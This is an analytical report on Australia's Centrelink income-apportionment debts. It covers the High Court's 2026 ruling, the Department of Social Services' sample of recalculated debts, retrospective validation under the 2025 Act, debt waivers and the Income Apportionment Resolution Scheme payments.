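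The judges agreed with Kennett that the debt arises automatically and that only a court can settle its amount conclusively. But they did not accept that the formula must therefore work without any official's judgement. They wrote that the rate calculator "is framed in terms of a process", as a set of instructions for someone who has to form opinions on the evidence. Some of those instructions expressly depend on the Secretary's opinion, such as whether a person is a member of a couple. Staff also use the calculator to set current payments, and the law encourages them to work promptly and cheaply. The judges saw this as a reason not to require long inquiries into dates.

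The wording was also mandatory, since income "is to be taken into account". The judges could not accept that Parliament meant staff to ignore money they knew a person had received just because they could not tell when the person earned it.

This answers Chaplin's argument well but Kennett's less completely. The judges did not discuss Kennett's proposal to combine fortnights and recover a provable minimum, which would have taken at least some of the disputed income into account. They also did not say what should happen when the date of receipt is unknown too. Their interpretation makes the calculation workable, but the result still depends on which records survive.

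People who reported accurately at the time may be in a better position than Chaplin. The judges favoured an interpretation that lets staff rely on what recipients report, but added that nobody should benefit from withholding information or reporting it incorrectly. A correct fortnightly report could be evidence of when someone earned the money, though the court did not have to decide this. Thawley and Hespe had suggested that the Secretary might choose not to demand repayment if lost records would probably have shown a higher entitlement.

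### How each side read the ruling

The old calculations are valid because the December 2025 Act validates past actions that would have been invalid "merely because income apportionment was used" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The High Court did not hold that apportionment had been lawful, and the Secretary had not asked it to.

Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) therefore still describes apportionment as unlawful. Legal Aid NSW, which had supported Chaplin's interpretation in the Federal Court, took the ruling to mean that DSS "can" count income on receipt if nobody knows when the person earned it. The judges actually held that staff must do so.

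*High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026), by Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Chaplin, states that the court found "a range of alternative methods" for recalculating debts. This is too broad, because the court gave one rule, although the fortnight in which that rule counts income depends on the evidence. Both organisations also called for a six-year limit on pursuing old debts.

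Lye, the Secretary of DSS, accurately said that the court had "unanimously accepted the Secretary's preferred construction". He had said much the same after the Federal Court's 2025 ruling, but with less justification, because Thawley and Hespe had reached the result he had argued for mainly through reasoning he had not emphasised.

Chaplin told Victoria Legal Aid that the outcome was a relief after a long and stressful process, and that he had come to see the case as being about other people's unfair debts as well as his own.

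## Waiver, recalculation or retrospective validation

While the courts considered Chaplin's debt of less than $1,000, the government had to decide what to do about millions of others. According to the Department of Social Services, about 3 million people owe or once owed the 5.5 million potentially affected debts, worth $4.4 billion in total. The median debt was $330. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had fully repaid 97% of them. More than half belonged to people who no longer received Centrelink payments. The count excludes the debts of people who have died and debts overturned on review.

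The government could waive the debts, recalculate them, or ask Parliament to declare the old calculations valid. The best choice depended partly on how inaccurate the debts were, and most of the evidence on that came from one small sample.

### The sample of 970 debts

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Services Australia examined 1,000 debts from 2003 onwards. It chose them to represent the payments and years in which staff had probably used apportionment. Staff checked the files by hand and found apportionment in 614 of the 970 debts that involved employment income, or 63%. They could recalculate only 409 of those 614, because the other 205 files didn't contain enough information about the person's earnings.

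On recalculation, 272 debts fell, 126 rose and 11 stayed the same. DSS reports a median change of less than $100. The Parliamentary Library cites a summary, released by Services Australia under freedom of information law, in which the counts differ slightly. The median reduction was $99.14 and the average reduction was $194.11, so some debts had been wrong by much more than the median suggests. The median increase was $66.88. Officials have sometimes overstated the share of debts that rose. The table in DSS's analysis gives 31%, but the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee's *Chapter 1* (2025), the opening of its report on the government's bill, cites a DSS official's figure of 35 to 40%.

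DSS stresses that more than 90% of the recalculated debts were still above zero, but 29 of the 409 fell to zero or below. If the same proportions held across all 5.5 million debts, about 250,000 would have been raised against people who owed nothing. This estimate is rough because many of the 5.5 million debts are older than any in the sample, and those with missing records may differ from the rest.

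A more basic problem with treating the recalculated figures as correct is that only about 5% of the recalculations used evidence of the exact days on which the person earned the money. In most of the others, staff counted the income in the fortnight when the employer paid it. The sample therefore mainly compares two ways of handling missing dates. It doesn't show how far the debts were from what people would have owed if their timesheets had survived. Staff also didn't ask employers or banks for more records, which might have filled some of the gaps.

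Services Australia left out family and child care payments, although an error in someone's main benefit could affect those too. It separately reviewed 150 debts that the AAT had decided. Of the 42 it could recalculate, 28 fell, by a median of $351.99. It also checked 1,000 records of back payments but could recalculate only five, far too few to show how many people had been underpaid because of apportionment.

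### The six options

DSS compared six options in its impact analysis. The costs it gives are regulatory burden, the value of the time that people, businesses and community organisations would spend over ten years. They exclude refunds and Services Australia's staff wages.

| Option | Regulatory burden | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the debts paused | No added cost | −3 |
| Waive and refund all potentially affected debts | Saving of $18.2 million | −1 |
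| Identify and recalculate all affected debts | $1,422 million | −8 |
| Validate apportionment retrospectively | $2.8 million | +1 |
| Validate it, and waive up to $200 of each paused debt | $2.8 million, less a saving of $3.6 million | +1 |
| Validate it, and open a payment scheme | $2.8 million plus $55.9 million | +2 |

DSS concluded, convincingly, that recalculating the debts was not feasible. Services Australia estimated that a simple debt takes 7.5 hours to recalculate and a complex one takes 30. If 63% of the 5.5 million debts were affected and all of those were simple, the work would take about 26 million hours, or roughly 15,000 people working full time for a year. DSS also expected to need 2.6 million requests to employers and banks for records that many of them would no longer have.

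Senior officials marked each option from −3 to +3 for fairness and timeliness to six groups, then averaged the two marks for each group and added the results. Each group counted equally, so inconvenience to employers mattered as much as fairness to the people with the debts. The officials gave full waiver the highest possible mark for fairness to people whose debts were affected, higher than the mark they gave the payment scheme. Waiver lost points because refunds would take years, and because the officials thought it unfair to other benefit recipients and the public. Before rounding, waiver's marks add up to −0.5 and the winning option's to 1.5.

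### The arguments over waiver

The government argued against a full waiver because it would have had to refund all of the roughly $4 billion people had already repaid, including money from the 37% of debts that apportionment probably hadn't affected and from people whose debts apportionment had reduced. Staff can't separate these debts from the others without checking each file. People with tax debts or other Centrelink debts would still have to pay. The responsible ministers, Gallagher and Plibersek (2025), also emphasised in their announcement, *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system*, that apportionment had often changed a debt only slightly.

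Waiving only the unpaid debts would have been cheaper, but people who had repaid theirs would have received nothing. DSS made this objection to the $200 partial waiver.

In his second report of 2023, Anderson suggested that a large-scale waiver might be the fairest option if individual reviews would take several more years. In his September 2025 submission on the bill, he wrote that DSS's comparison with other debtors ignored the difference between people whose debts resulted from an agency's failure to follow the law and people whose debts did not. He argued that it might be fair to treat the two groups differently, especially after years of uncertainty. If the officials had fully accepted this argument and given waiver a neutral mark for fairness to other recipients and the public, its total would have equalled the winning option's. But their fairness marks also reflected a concern that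 processing millions of refunds would take staff away from current claims.

Anderson's distinction is hard to apply in practice, because the government could not tell which people belonged in which group. It works better for the paused debts, since everyone who held one had been through the delay. DSS did not score a full waiver of these debts, even though Economic Justice Australia (EJA), the peak body for community legal centres working on social security, had publicly called for one. DSS valued the debts at $1.1 billion. The Australian Greens' *Additional Comments*, citing a later answer from the department, put the amount the government could still collect at about $650 million. DSS's best argument against a full waiver is the size of the debts, which averaged $7,880, while the median correction in the sample was under $100.

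Many of the groups that wanted a waiver still welcomed the payments the government offered instead. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) said it had "long called for these debts to be waived" but supported the announcement. National Legal Aid (2025), which represents the country's legal aid commissions, also supported it.

Retrospective validation met stronger opposition. Christopher Rudge, the legal scholar who with O'Donovan had criticised the Federal Court's ruling, told the Senate committee that if Parliament allowed it at all, it should be "an absolute exception". Anglicare Australia, a network of welfare charities, argued that it would deny people proper consideration of their cases and undermine confidence in the rule of law. Parliament's human rights committee asked the minister what remedy would remain for people whose debts had no legal basis when the government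 raised them.

The Parliamentary Library found no justification for validation in the bill's explanatory memorandum, though DSS offered one in its impact analysis. DSS said apportionment was a reasonable way to assess people's needs, citing the fact that it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". This is weak evidence, because few recipients could have noticed the method, let alone checked it against the Act. DSS has a better argument in the cost of recalculation, which could also divert staff from people who need payments now.

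The Greens replied that validation would save little work, because people could still ask for reviews involving recalculation. But far fewer people would ask for a review than the 3 million whose debts might otherwise need reviewing. The explanatory memorandum also describes reviews on grounds other than apportionment alone.

The Senate committee's only recommendation was that the Senate pass the bill. In *Additional Comments*, three Coalition senators, Antic, Blyth and Collins, supported the bill's aims but objected that it left the details of the payment scheme to the minister.

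### What the 2025 Act changed

The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (Act No. 79 of 2025) became law on 4 December 2025. Its validation provisions took effect the next day and cover income from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020. If apportionment was the only legal flaw in a past decision, the law now treats that decision as always having been valid. Other errors, such as a wrong earnings figure, can still be challenged.

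The Act does not validate Robodebt's income averaging. However, this exclusion lists the compliance programs that made up Robodebt without mentioning tax-office data. According to the Parliamentary Library, this makes it unclear whether the Act validates debts that staff in those programs calculated from payslips using apportionment. There could be many such debts. About 202,000 members of the Robodebt class action were ineligible for a settlement payment because their debts were based on payslips, bank statements or other information they had provided.

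Parliament also preserved claims under the "general law", or judge-made law, such as claims for the return of money paid by mistake. People who already had such a claim can pursue it in the Federal Court as if Parliament had never passed the Act. They would still have to prove that they had paid too much under the old law, so the High Court's 2026 ruling on how to count income with no known earning date would probably matter to these claims.

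For new decisions about old fortnights, the Act sets out three approaches in a fixed order:

1. If the available information identifies the Centrelink fortnight in which the person earned the income, staff count it there.
2. If it does not, but the dates of the pay period are known, staff apportion the income.
3. If neither is known, staff count the income in the fortnight when the person received it.

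DSS had argued in court for moving directly from the first approach to the third. The High Court agreed in June 2026, but Parliament had already inserted apportionment between the two.

The change affects payslips like Chaplin's, which showed $473.55 for days in two Centrelink fortnights. Under the High Court's ruling, the whole sum belongs in the later fortnight, when he received it. If staff made a fresh decision today and still couldn't tell which days he had worked, they would apportion the sum as Centrelink unlawfully did the first time, counting $202.95 in the earlier fortnight and $270.60 in the later one.

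Anderson was also concerned about criminal convictions. Prosecutors must prove the material facts beyond reasonable doubt, and a court may have convicted someone of taking a sum that staff had calculated incorrectly. The government has contacted 159 people whose prosecutions between May 2018 and May 2023 involved apportionment. Anderson found nothing in the bill that directly addressed remedies for these people. Services Australia says they can appeal and ask for a recalculation. It also argues that an error in the amount does not change a person's intent to commit fraud.

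### The proposed six-year limit

Staff can still make new decisions about fortnights before December 2020, so people may have to answer questions about wages they earned many years ago. In 2016, Parliament removed a six-year limit on proceedings to recover social security debts. The Robodebt royal commission recommended restoring the limit and saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

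Andrew Wilkie, an independent MP, moved amendments to restore the limit. In *Centrelink's forever debts must end* (2025), he points out that most people would have lost the evidence by then, and that even the tax office requires them to keep records for only five years. The Greens and EJA also supported a limit, but the Act does not include one.

The sample supports Wilkie's point about evidence, since a third of its apportioned debts could not be recalculated from the files. Wilkie says the limit would stop Centrelink from raising debts for payments people received more than six years earlier. By the end of December 2026, the limit would cover every fortnight in which apportionment could have affected a payment.

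### The small-debt waiver

The Act also made it easier to waive small debts of any kind. Previously, staff generally had to waive a social security debt of less than $200 if it would cost too much to recover, unless it was at least $50 and they could deduct it from the person's benefits. Since 20 March 2026 they have had to waive any debt below $250, a threshold that rises with inflation each July. ACOSS wanted a higher threshold because the $200 limit would have passed $440 if governments had indexed it from the start.

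The new rule applies to debts that Centrelink raises or changes after that date. A separate one-off waiver covers amounts below $250 that Centrelink had on file but had not yet raised as debts. The government expected these measures to remove about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26.

Most of the 1.2 million debts were probably not apportionment debts, although Gallagher and Plibersek announced the figure together with the apportionment payments. The Parliamentary Library traces Services Australia's backlog of 2.3 million possible debts largely to pauses during the COVID-19 pandemic and natural disasters. Only about 87,000 potential overpayments are on hold because of apportionment. The waiver does not refund people who have already repaid a small apportionment debt.

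### The Resolution Scheme

The government's remedy for past apportionment is the Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme, which opened on 30 January 2026 and closes on 29 January 2027. It covers debts that Centrelink raised before 5 December 2025 for periods between 20 September 2003 and 6 December 2020. People must apply, and Services Australia then checks whether apportionment affected each debt. The payment depends on the debt's total value on 30 January 2026, regardless of how much the person has repaid.

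| Value of the debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than $200 | The full value |
| $200 to $1,999 | $200 |
| $2,000 to $4,999 | $400 |
| $5,000 or more | $600 |

The payments are generous compared with the typical error in the sample. A $200 payment is about twice the median reduction, and people whose debts were too low can also receive one. But there is no higher payment for people who can prove a larger loss. Among the AAT cases where recalculation reduced the debt, the average reduction was $608.14, slightly more than the maximum payment.

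The $600 limit applies to each debt, although the Greens described it as a limit for each person. In the Parliamentary Library's example, someone with five debts of $300 could receive $1,000, while someone with a single debt of $15,000 would receive only $600.

DSS chose the 2003 starting date because a change to the Act that year made apportionment clearly unlawful for most payments. People with earlier debts therefore get no payment, though the validation applies to their debts too.

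Payment does not cancel the debt. Someone who still owes $15,000 can accept $600 and will continue to owe $15,000.

Under the Act, a person who accepts an offer also gives up "any claim" that results directly or indirectly from the use of apportionment on their own or their partner's income, including a claim in a class action. This is broader than Services Australia's description of a release relating to the particular debt. Someone with several debts may therefore want legal advice before accepting a payment for one of them. Anglicare warned that people on low incomes might feel they had no choice but to accept.

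The usual system of social security reviews and appeals does not apply to decisions under the scheme. The minister had to set up a separate review process, and DSS planned for internal reviews only. People can still use the usual system to challenge the debt itself, and Services Australia says that applying to the scheme does not affect this right. EJA had asked Parliament to state that accepting a payment would not affect it either, but the Act contains no such statement.

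DSS expected about 900,000 people to lodge applications covering 1.6 million debts, and thought roughly 1 million of those debts would qualify. It called these numbers highly uncertain, and the Parliamentary Library could not tell how DSS had calculated them. Anderson and ACOSS both doubted that 12 months would be long enough to reach everyone eligible. By 4 September 2026, Services Australia had begun telling applicants whether they qualified, but its page on the scheme gave no totals for applications or payments. The agency could not say when each applicant would hear, and DSS has allowed until June 2029 to process all the applications.
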